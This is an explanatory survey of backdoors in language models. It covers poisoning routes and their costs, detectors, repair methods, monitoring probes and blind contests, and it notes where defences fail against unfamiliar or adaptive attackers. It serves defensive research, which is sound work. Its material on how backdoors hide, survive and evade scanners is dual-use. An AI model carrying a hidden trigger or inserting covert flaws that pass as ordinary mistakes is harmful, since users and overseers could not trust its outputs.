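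Backdoors are also unlikely to be discovered through the harm they do. A hidden flaw that a backdoored model inserts into a program looks like an ordinary mistake, and a user who finds it will probably correct the code without asking why the model wrote it. A company that found a backdoor in its own model would have commercial reasons to remove it without disclosing it.

None of this is evidence that backdoors are common. Attackers have easier options, such as malware in model files and prompt injections. An attacker who poisons pretraining data may have to wait months for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Criminals who want quick profits may therefore ignore backdoors, which may partly explain why there are no confirmed cases.

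### From a possible attack to a likely one

The chance that a particular model will harm its users through a backdoor depends on several things. Someone has to attempt an attack, the poison has to reach the training data, the backdoor has to survive the rest of training, and the trigger has to appear when the model is in use. As a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(entry | attempt) × P(survival | entry) × P(activation | survival)

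The experiments mainly measure whether a backdoor survives and how often the trigger produces the behaviour. Hu and colleagues assume that the poisoned documents enter the pretraining text at random positions, and Souly and colleagues insert the documents themselves. Their results are good evidence that a backdoor can take hold in models of the sizes they tested, but they can't be used to estimate the other probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker gets poisoned documents into the pretraining text.

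Some separate evidence concerns how poisoned data could enter training sets. The data security guidance of May 2025 cites the 2023 research, which estimated that an attacker could gain control of enough of some published datasets to poison them for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. The same research estimated that malicious edits could reach up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. These figures describe opportunities for attack, which developers could reduce by filtering the text or verifying each download. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study which found that poisoned content can get through a realistic process for collecting web pages.

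The probability of an attempt is the least certain of all, and the government statements and the survey are too vague to yield a number. The probability also varies with the target. Few attackers would gain much from a backdoor in a hobbyist's adapter, but a hostile state might spend years trying to backdoor a model that writes code for military chips. An average over all published models would therefore be of little use to a chip designer, even if somebody could measure it.

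## How do the defences work, and what do their authors report?

Defenders can make the later steps of an attack less likely to succeed, though they can do little to stop somebody from attempting one. Screening the training data keeps out some of the poisoned data, and certain training methods stop the model from learning a backdoor. Defenders can also scan a finished model for signs of a backdoor, alter its weights, or monitor its inputs and outputs in use. Most research concerns finished models. Researchers have usually tested their defences on backdoors they planted themselves, in open models with at most about 15 billion parameters.

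### Screening the training data

Poisoned examples have to teach a model to link a trigger with a behaviour, and this link can leave a statistical trace in the data. In classification, for example, the words of a trigger turn up unusually often beside the target label. Yan and colleagues built a defence called DeBITE on this idea in 2023, according to a review of earlier work by Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. DeBITE scores each word by how strongly it leans towards one label, then removes the highest-scoring words from the training set. A standard score of this kind is:

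z(w) = (p_w − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n_w)

Here n_w is the number of examples that contain the word w, p_w is the share of those examples that carry the label, and p₀ is the label's share of the whole dataset. Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive, and a certain word appears in 100 reviews, 90 of them positive. Its score is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 8, far higher than chance would produce. The word might belong to a trigger, but it might also be an ordinary positive word such as "delightful", so a strict threshold removes useful information along with the poison.

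DeBITE lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of all three attacks that Yan and colleagues tried. They tested it only on single-sentence classification, and it needs word counts from the full training set. A model that writes free text or code has no short list of labels to compare those counts against, so the method does not apply to it directly. Web-scale datasets are even harder to screen, because a very small amount of poison can be effective.

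### Training so that a backdoor does not take hold

Instead of finding the poison, a developer can arrange for a disposable part of the system to learn the backdoor. In 2024, Graf, Liu and Chen, in *Two Heads are Better than One*, trained a main model together with several smaller "expert" models whose job was to learn the features of triggers. The method belongs to a family known as products of experts, in which the models' predictions are multiplied during training:

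p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_experts(y | x)

If the small models already predict the attacker's label for a poisoned example, the combined prediction is close to that label. The training error is then small, so training does little to teach the main model the link between the trigger and the label. After training, the developer keeps only the main model. Using several small models lets the defence cover several kinds of trigger at once. The defence depends on the small models learning triggers more readily than they learn the real task, because otherwise they would also learn what the main model needs to learn.

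A more recent method, from a paper of October 2026, applies a similar idea inside a single model. It is one of three defences that Antipov (2026) covered in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a November 2026 article on a Russian security news site. The method's designers added several specialised blocks to a model and controlled how the work was divided among them, so that the malicious behaviour ended up in one chosen block. Before release, the developer switches that block off by setting a single control value to zero. The designers tested this on four families of models, three kinds of attack and two kinds of task. In most tests the ASR fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent, with little change in ordinary answers.

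The method works only if training puts the backdoor in the right block. Training has to do this without labels showing which examples are poisoned, since a developer who had those labels could delete the examples. The developer also has to control the training, so anyone who receives a finished model cannot use the method.

### Scanning a finished model

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on three signs that Microsoft's researchers found in backdoored models.

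The first sign appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most affect the next word. In a backdoored model, the words of the trigger draw attention to themselves almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much less varied, which researchers measure by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens y. A request for a poem has many reasonable continuations, so the entropy is high. If a trigger makes the model give the same reply every time, the entropy falls almost to zero.

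The second sign is that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. Language models memorise parts of their training data. When Microsoft's researchers prompted models with only the special markers that normally structure a chat, the models responded with fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.

The third sign is that triggers are "fuzzy". A partial or corrupted version of the trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token from it is enough. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger.

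The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out fragments that stand out, and scores each fragment by how closely its effects match these three signs. It then ranks the possible triggers for a person to check. The scanner uses only forward passes, the calculations a model runs to produce text, so it takes much less computation than training.

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors added. It describes the scanner as effective, with a low rate of false positives, but its announcement gives no detection rates. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where one of the authors is affiliated, lists the full paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The scanner has difficulty with varied outputs such as insecure code. Microsoft also warns that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner,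 and that nobody has yet adapted it to models that handle images or sound. Some models may also leak little about their backdoors. In one outside test, reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. According to Hasan and Hossain, its designers argued that a backdoor strongly links the tokens of that output, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible start of the output and follows the continuations that stay highly probable across many harmless prompts. A long chain of such continuations suggests a planted output. The scanner needs the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights.

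The BAIT paper reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 in tests on 153 models with six kinds of attack. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hasan and Hossain note that an attacker who knows about BAIT can evade it.

Some users can only send text and read the answers. For them, Hasan and Hossain propose "self-feeding", in which each answer becomes the next prompt:

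xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ)

Here f(x) is the model's answer to the prompt x. The tester starts with an ordinary request, such as one for a joke or a coffee recipe, then feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text should drift from the opening request towards the model's fine-tuning data. If that data contained triggers, one may appear in an answer and activate the backdoor when the tester feeds that answer back. Like Microsoft's scanner, the method exploits the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce their poisoned data.

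Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 opening prompts on each. Self-feeding exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. It worked for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model and raised two false alarms, for a precision of 92 per cent. The comparison method, repeating the same prompt, worked for only one combination.

A single opening prompt therefore finds a backdoor less than one time in five. Twenty prompts would find about 99 per cent of backdoors if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.808²⁰ ≈ 0.986), but they are not, because no starting point exposed one model's backdoor. Hasan and Hossain also report that chains of four steps find the same five models with no false alarms and 60 per cent fewer queries. They derived this shorter length from the same experiment, so it needs testing on new models.

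The planted behaviours were also easy to recognise, because Hasan and Hossain had trained the models to produce explicit malicious text. The method needs some way of spotting malicious output, and a subtle error in code would be much harder to notice, even if the chain of answers activated the backdoor.

### Repairing a model by making it more stable

Repair methods aim to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger first. One group treats the backdoor as an instability inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers per token, called a hidden state, into another. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, found that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, but that a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored one. They measured this with cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists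 of numbers point in the same direction:

L_cons = average over layers l and tokens t of [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l − 1, t))]

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state of token t after layer l. A larger L_cons means that neighbouring layers agree less.

The defender does not have the trigger, so CROW simulates one. For each batch of clean text, the method works out which small change to the input's numerical form, E, would increase the inconsistency most, and applies it:

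E′ = E + ε × sign(∂L_cons / ∂E)

It then trains the model to keep its layers consistent despite this change, while still predicting ordinary text well:

L_total = L_language + α × L_cons(E′)

The constant ε sets the size of the disturbance, and α sets how strongly training favours consistency. If every layer passes on small disturbances without amplifying them, a trigger should no longer change the output much. The defender needs the model's weights and 100 clean examples, but no clean copy of the model. Repair took less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

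Min and colleagues tested CROW on Llama-2 and CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on Mistral-7B. For backdoors that changed the sentiment of the model's answers, CROW reduced the average ASR across five attacks on the smaller Llama-2 model from 33.2 to 0.5 per cent. For a backdoor that inserted a fixed line into Python code, the ASR after repair was 0.9 per cent on the smaller CodeLlama model and 3.0 per cent on the larger one. This result provides little evidence about whether CROW can remove subtle sabotage, because inserting a fixed line is much simpler than adapting a flaw to each program.

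Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5 per cent, but in their own results it left an ASR of 19.6 per cent against a backdoor that made the smaller Llama-2 model refuse requests. Raising α by 1 reduced this to less than 3 per cent. They could tell that the first setting had failed because they knew the trigger and could measure the ASR. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR and could easily stop at the weaker setting.

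In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared hidden states with and without the trigger in several backdoored models. They found that within each model, the trigger shifted the hidden states in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt. A defender can therefore search for this shift inside the model, which is easier than trying every possible combination of words.

BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, it looks for a single shift δ that makes the model misbehave on many harmful requests xᵢ at once:

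δ* = argmin over δ of average [loss(F(xᵢ, δ), unwanted answer) − loss(F(xᵢ, δ), safe answer)]

F(x, δ) is the model's output when the method adds δ to the hidden states of the last few tokens at a chosen layer. A low loss means that an answer is likely, so this step makes unwanted answers more likely and safe ones less so. In the second step, BEEAR adjusts the model's weights θ so that it gives safe answers even when the shift is present:

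θ* = argmin over θ of {average loss(F(xᵢ, δ*), safe answer) + average loss(F(xⱼ), good answer)}

The second term uses ordinary tasks xⱼ to preserve general ability. The two steps repeat until the model's performance on a separate set of tasks stabilises.

To use BEEAR, a defender needs the model's weights and examples of safe and unwanted answers, but not detailed knowledge of the behaviour the attacker planted. For harmful requests, a single word of agreement was enough to represent the unwanted answer. Zeng, Sun and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. In the two produced by an attack on training with human feedback, BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from more than 95 per cent to less than 1 per cent. In a Mistral-7B model with a backdoor that produced insecure code, the rate fell from 47 per cent to 0. For that test, they used 95 per cent of one combined dataset to plant the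 backdoor and the other 5 per cent for the defence. A company that downloads a model would rarely have data so close to the attacker's.

### Repairing a model by planting known backdoors

In a second group of repair methods, the defender deliberately plants a backdoor, learns how it works and removes the unknown backdoor along with it. This can work if different backdoors operate in similar ways inside a model.

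Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether backdoors are similar enough for this to work. For each trigger t, they measured the average change that it causes in the model's internal activity:

TAC(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

Iwahana and colleagues compared these changes for pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two writing styles, the cosine similarity in the middle and later layers was between 0.8 and 1. For triggers of different types, it was still between 0.6 and 0.8. They acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise because the models' final answers were alike.

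The repair has two phases. The defender first chooses a dummy trigger and trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain it, then trains the model to refuse those same requests. The defender never needs to see the attacker's trigger. Each phase used 200 examples containing the dummy trigger. A developer can include the first phase in the original training, and a recipient can carry out both phases on a finished model.

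On finished Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B models, the ASR of the unknown backdoors fell from 55–93 per cent to 0–7 per cent. The triggers were a string of characters, a writing style and a sentence structure. Each test used only 99 prompts, so an ASR of 1 per cent represents one successful attack.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests could lower the ASR by itself, so Iwahana and colleagues tested the Llama model with fine-tuning on refusals alone. This left ASRs of 58, 88 and 24 per cent for the three triggers. The full method, which also plants and removes a dummy backdoor, left 1, 7 and 2 per cent. They also ran CROW and BEEAR on the Llama model, and both did much worse than in their designers' own tests. The full method lowered Mistral's helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

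The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. A dummy backdoor that made a model insulting did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different aims, although this would take more computation and might harm the model's general ability. They did not test adaptive attacks.

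In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, presented at the ICLR conference, Li and Kim (2026) try to remove backdoors without knowing the attacker's aim. Their defence is another of the three in Antipov's article. They first worked out where a backdoor is stored. Each block of a language model contains an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token separately. In a poisoned Llama-2-7B model, undoing the changes to all the attention modules left the backdoor intact, but undoing the changes to all the MLPs removed it. The backdoor was also spread across many blocks, and it survived unless Li and Kim undid the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive ones. This explains why removing a few suspicious parts of a model is seldom enough.

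Their method creates six pairs of models from the suspicious one. Both models in a pair receive further training on the same clean data, but one also learns a new backdoor with its own trigger and behaviour. Subtracting the weights of one from those of the other isolates the effect of the new backdoor:

Δᵢ = θᵢ(with new backdoor) − θᵢ(clean training only)

Any backdoor that was already in the suspicious model is present in both halves of the pair, so it largely cancels out. The method then scores each channel j, a small group of weights inside an MLP:

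sⱼ = average over i of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ × average over pairs (i, k) of max{0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)}

The first term is large if new backdoors change the channel a lot, and the second is large if they change it in the same direction each time. Li and Kim call the high-scoring channels the "backdoor signature". The defender resets these channels, which made up 3 per cent of the MLP channels in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 8 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter one. Brief training on about 200 clean examples then restores the model's fluency.

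The results depend heavily on the behaviour that the attacker planted. These are averages over five attacks when the defender could change all the weights, or only those of an adapter:

| Model | Behaviour | ASR before repair | After repair, all weights | After repair, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Altered sentiment | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusing requests | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
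| Llama-2-13B | Altered sentiment | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusing requests | 84.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

In the weakest case, more than a quarter of triggered prompts still produced a refusal. The repair also did not fully restore the model's general ability. In a test with one of the attacks, the smaller model scored slightly below a clean one on eight general benchmarks after a repair of all its weights. On school mathematics problems it scored 17.6 per cent, up from 13.6 per cent before the repair but below the clean model's 23.0 per cent.

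A further test by Li and Kim raises doubts about part of the explanation. They removed the second term from the score, so that it ignored whether different backdoors changed a channel in the same direction. The ASR was 10.3 per cent, against 10.7 per cent for the full score. The second term helped to preserve the model's general ability, but the size of the changes accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's removal. Using several new backdoors did help; the ASR in this test fell from 40.9 per cent with one pair of models to 10.7 per cent with six.

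Two other teams have used known backdoors in related ways. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes Locphylax, a method that plants known backdoors in a compromised model. The known and unknown backdoors then gather in the same region of the model's internal activity, and further training restores normal answers to both. The reported average ASR after repair is 4.4 per cent. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models in advance to build a general "prototype" of a backdoor, then suppresses only the parts of a submitted model that resemble it. A clean model should have few such parts, so the repair does it little harm, which is important for a service that receives many models, most of them probably clean.

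### Repairing an adapter without changing the base model

Adapters are easier to repair in one respect, because the backdoor can only be in the added weights if the base model is trustworthy. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a table of original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, so that the model uses W + BA. The remaining defence in Antipov's article, also by Li and Kim, looks for directions in these added weights that carry the influence of the backdoor and removes them. For a single direction u of length 1, the basic operation is:

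BA → (I − uuᵀ)BA

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The operation removes the adapter's contribution along u and keeps everything at right angles to it. Antipov reports that the method reduced the ASR from nearly 100 per cent to less than 10 per cent without retraining the suspicious weights. The method depends on the defender being able to estimate the right directions, and on useful skills not lying along them. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) adds that a low ASR straight after such a repair can hide dormant remains of the backdoor.

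In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adjust directions instead of deleting them. They argue that planting a backdoor distorts an adapter's geometry relative to its base model, and their method realigns the adapter layer by layer. In tests with five attacks and three models, each patch took at most 20 seconds to build. Speed matters because public sites host so many adapters.

### Filtering and monitoring a model in use

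A defender who cannot repair a model can still check what goes into it. ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, removes words that look out of place. Hasan and Hossain describe how it scores each word i in an input x by how much the text's perplexity falls without it:

sᵢ = perplexity(x) − perplexity(x without word i)

ONION uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity, so the defender needs no access to the protected model's weights. A rare word in an ordinary sentence gets a high score, and ONION deletes it before the input reaches the protected model. In tests on small text classifiers, this cut the ASR by over 40 per cent on average and reduced clean accuracy by about one percentage point. ONION does not work when the trigger is a grammatical pattern, because there is no single odd word to remove. Code also contains many unusual names that a filter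 designed for prose could mistake for triggers.

Chain-of-Scrutiny, from 2025, also checks the output. It is based on the idea that a backdoor takes a shortcut from the trigger to the answer. The method asks the model to explain its reasoning step by step, then compares the explanation with the answer and treats a conflict as a warning sign. Hasan and Hossain report that it caught more than 80 per cent of backdoor inputs in most tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. It needs only ordinary access to an online service, but it depends on the model's ability to reason, so it may work badly with smaller models. The tests used tasks such as multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer plainly contradicts sound reasoning, but a hidden weakness in a long program may not contradict the accompanying explanation.

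If the defender runs the model, a monitor can also read its internal activity. Anthropic proposed this in 2024 in a post called *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A linear probe is a very simple detector that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state h(x):

score(x) = w · h(x)

The monitor raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The weights w define a direction, and *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that Anthropic built this direction from six questions. The defender can therefore build a probe without knowing the trigger. The method assumes that the model's activity differs along this direction when it is about to misbehave. A probe only detects a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues found that pushing a model's activity along a direction built from the same questions switched backdoors off no better than pushing it in random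 directions.

The published results for these defences are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, attacks and definitions of success:

| Defence | Stage | Access needed | Key assumption | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBITE | Before training | Labelled training data | Trigger words lean towards one label | Lower ASR for three attacks on text classifiers |
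| Removable block | During training | Training process | The backdoor can be steered into one block | ASR from 100% to 0–10% in most tests |
| Microsoft's scanner | Scanning | Model files | The model leaks its poisoned data, and triggers alter attention and output | Effective with few false positives; no rates in the announcement |
| BAIT | Scanning | Probabilities of next tokens | The tokens of the attacker's text predict one another | Average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models |
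| Self-feeding | Scanning | Text queries | Answers drift towards the fine-tuning data, and malicious output is recognisable | Backdoors found in 5 of 6 models |
| CROW | Repair | Weights, 100 clean examples | Triggers disrupt the change from layer to layer | Average ASR from 33.2% to 0.5% (altered sentiment, Llama-2-7B) |
| BEEAR | Repair | Weights, examples of safe and unwanted answers | A trigger shifts hidden states in a uniform direction | ASR from 47% to 0% (insecure code, Mistral-7B) |
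| Dummy backdoor | Training or repair | Weights, knowledge of the attacker's aim | Backdoors with the same aim share internal mechanisms | ASR from 55–93% to 0–7% on three finished models |
| Backdoor signature | Repair | Weights or adapter, about 200 clean examples | Different backdoors change the same channels | Average ASR after repair between 0.9% and 26.5% |
| ONION | In use | Input text | Trigger words make the text less predictable | ASR cut by over 40% on average (small classifiers) |
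| Chain-of-Scrutiny | In use | Text queries | The attacker's answer conflicts with the model's reasoning | Mostly more than 80% of backdoor inputs caught |
| Linear probes | In use | Internal activity | Misbehaviour shows along one direction | Anthropic reports that they can catch sleeper agents |

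## Do defences hold against backdoors they were not built for?

Most published results for these defences come from their designers, who also chose the backdoors for the tests. In practice, the attacker chooses the trigger and how to poison the data, and keeps both secret. Existing defences did much worse when other researchers tried them on unfamiliar kinds of backdoor or tested how well a defender could find an unknown trigger.

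### Defences that stop only one kind of poisoning

In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues compared four defences against backdoors planted by dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging film reviews as positive or negative, and responding to safety-related requests. For each task and each kind of poisoning, they tried a rare token, a natural phrase and a writing style as the trigger, giving nine dirty-label and nine clean-label backdoors per model.

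BEEAR and CROW repair a model by countering the disturbance that a trigger causes in its hidden states. RepGuard tries to separate the features that carry a backdoor from those that serve the ordinary task. DeCE, which its designers built for code models, changes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The average attack success rates (ASRs) that remained were:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, dirty-label | Llama-3.1-8B, clean-label | Gemma-2-9B, dirty-label | Gemma-2-9B, clean-label | Qwen2.5-7B, dirty-label | Qwen2.5-7B, clean-label |
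|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% | 13.9% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 84.7% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% | 13.3% | 87.6% | 10.1% | 85.2% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% | 87.4% | 26.8% | 84.8% | 22.4% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 60.6% | 51.8% | 57.5% |

BEEAR and CROW worked fairly well against dirty-label backdoors and hardly at all against clean-label ones, while RepGuard did the reverse. A defender who does not know how the attacker poisoned the data cannot tell which to use. DeCE had the best worst-case result on all three models, but on Llama that still meant an attack success rate of more than 60 per cent. Zeng and colleagues tested each defence separately, so it is unclear whether a defender could combine two of them without damaging the model.

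The size of the improvement is uncertain because Zeng and colleagues list identical undefended ASRs for all three models, which is very unlikely for models trained separately. For one dirty-label backdoor in the Llama model, they give an undefended ASR of 82.4 per cent in this comparison and 61.2 per cent elsewhere in the paper. The discrepancy mainly affects the safety task. On the other two tasks, the undefended ASR is above 90 per cent in both sets of figures, and the defences split in the same way.

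### Tracing the split to features inside the model

To find out why the defences split, Zeng and colleagues started from their comparison of clean and poisoned models with and without the trigger. For a phrase trigger in the Gemma model on the news task, the margin in favour of the attacker's label changed as follows, relative to the clean model on ordinary inputs:

| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
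| Clean model | 0 | +0.5 |
| Poisoned model | about 0 | +18.7 |

If the trigger and the poisoned weights simply added their separate effects, the margin would have risen by about 0.5. It rose by 18.7, so the remaining 18.2, or 97 per cent of the shift, exists only when the two meet:

18.7 = 0.5 (trigger alone) + 0.0 (weights alone) + 18.2 (both together)

This calculation measures the joint effect but does not locate it inside the model. Each of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state helps to represent many unrelated things at once. Zeng and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are small separate networks that rewrite a hidden state r as a much longer list z and then rebuild the original from it:

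z = σ(W_enc(r − b))

r̂ = W_dec z + b

The function σ keeps most entries of z at zero, and r̂ is the rebuilt hidden state. Each entry of z, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable thing, and its value shows how strongly that thing is present. The autoencoder for the Gemma model had about 131,000 features.

Each feature also has a direction in the hidden state, and this direction may favour one label over another. Zeng and colleagues calculated how much feature i contributes to the margin:

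contributionᵢ = zᵢ × (dᵢ · v)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and v is the direction that raises the score of the attacker's label above that of the true one. They selected about 60 features whose contributions changed most between normal operation and an active backdoor. They then sorted these features into four types according to how active each one was in the four combinations of model and input. They give one example of each type:

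| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction feature is almost inactive except when the poisoned model processes the trigger. A suppressed feature is normally active but switches off when the backdoor activates, probably because it supports the true label. A mixed feature is active during ordinary processing and becomes more active with the trigger. Poisoned training makes a weight-modified feature more active whether or not the trigger is present.

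Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label backdoors, making up 47 per cent of the selected features. In all 27 clean-label backdoors, mixed features were the most common type, at 46 per cent, and interaction features made up only 21 per cent. Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR and CROW rely on a sharp, separate change inside the model, which dirty-label backdoors provide. In a clean-label backdoor, much of the change occurs in features that the model also requires for ordinary tasks. RepGuard and DeCE reshape the model's representations more broadly, which suits these entangled features but does not directly target sharp, separate changes.

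The argument is plausible. In clean-label poisoning, the trigger appears only in texts that already contain real evidence for the target label, so the model can learn to treat the trigger as more evidence of the same kind. In dirty-label poisoning, the label contradicts the evidence in the text, so the model has to learn to let the trigger override that evidence.

However, the four types are not sharply distinct. "Mixed" covers any feature that fits none of the rules for the other three types. A feature counts as an interaction feature if its activation in the poisoned model with the trigger is more than twice its highest activation elsewhere, after a small allowance. If the required ratio were 1.5 instead of 2, the mixed feature in the table would be an interaction feature.

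Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds. On Gemma, their main settings gave 49.1 per cent interaction features for dirty-label backdoors and 18.1 per cent for clean-label ones. A slightly lower activation threshold made the gap much smaller, at 38.5 and 28.5 per cent. The Llama figures are harder to accept, because a stricter ratio can only reduce the number of interaction features in a fixed selection, but the reported dirty-label share goes from 76.3 per cent at a ratio of 1.5 to 48.7 at 2 and 92.2 at 2.5. Dirty-label backdoors had more interaction features than clean-label ones under every threshold they tried, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size. A more direct test of their explanation would be to check whether BEEAR is more successful against backdoors with a larger share of interaction features.

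### What the proposed remedy needs to know

Zeng and colleagues then tried to stop the backdoors by controlling the suspicious features while the model was running. This method, called clamping, first compares each feature's average activation on the inputs that need protection with its average on a small set of clean inputs:

sᵢ = |average on protected inputs − average on clean inputs| / (standard deviation on clean inputs + ε)

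The constant ε prevents division by zero. The method selects the features with the highest scores and replaces their activations with reference values from a trusted model. That model can be the public base model or a clean model fine-tuned for the same task.

Clamping was the only method in the comparison that worked against both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. On the Llama model, with the base model as the reference, the average ASR was at most 8.1 per cent for dirty-label backdoors and 9.6 per cent for clean-label ones. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, these maximums fell to 6.1 and 6.2 per cent. The highest single ASR was 28.2 per cent, for a writing-style trigger on the safety task with the base model as the reference. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most about four percentage points.

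The formula for choosing features can be used without knowing the trigger, the attacker's label or the type of poisoning, but it needs triggers to be fairly common among the protected inputs. In the poisoned model, the interaction feature in the table above rises from 0.4 to 14.1 when the input contains the trigger. Its average therefore rises by 13.7 if every protected input contains the trigger, but by only about 0.001 if one in 10,000 does, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

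The published ASRs also depend on knowledge that a real defender lacks. For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues reported the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy. As with CROW, a defender who does not know the trigger cannot choose the best setting this way. The clean fine-tuned reference is even less realistic, since anyone who had such a model could use it instead of the suspicious one. The public base model is easier to obtain, but the defender also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and few are public for instruction-following models.

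Zeng and colleagues describe clamping mainly as a check that the features they found drive the backdoor, and their results support this. The results are weaker evidence about how well clamping would protect a model whose backdoor nobody has seen. The tests also resembled classification tasks and did not include attackers who knew about the method.

### Blind tests and contests

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, began testing backdoor detectors in 2020. Research teams built the detectors, and separate evaluators ran them on data the teams had not seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. The tests covered image classifiers, text models and systems that learn by trial and error. They included large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023.

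*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had other models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the trigger. It needs far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

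Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues consider removing a known backdoor an unsolved problem, because a repair can leave vulnerabilities behind. They write that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. Results from Microsoft's scanner and BAIT suggest that this claim is too sweeping for backdoors with fixed outputs, but their designers tested them on much narrower sets of backdoors.

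TrojAI also found that models can develop vulnerabilities that nobody planted. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows also show grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them. Natural Trojans also make scan results harder to interpret, because a detector can find a cue that really affects a model nobody has tampered with.

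Two public contests focused on finding triggers in language models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 covered only backdoors that produce harmful behaviour. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest at the SaTML security conference, in which entrants looked for triggers that acted as universal jailbreaks in models based on LLaMA-7B. These entrants knew what a successful trigger would do, but a company that downloads a model may not know whether to look for unsafe answers, political bias or flawed code.

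### Finding a trigger when the behaviour is known

ToxScreen, released in July 2026, is a benchmark for the same problem. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained clean versions for comparison. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a negative tone, or write negatively about a particular person. Defenders in their threat model have the weights and know which behaviour to look for, but don't know whether the model has a backdoor or what triggers it. They also have no training data and no trusted copy of the model.

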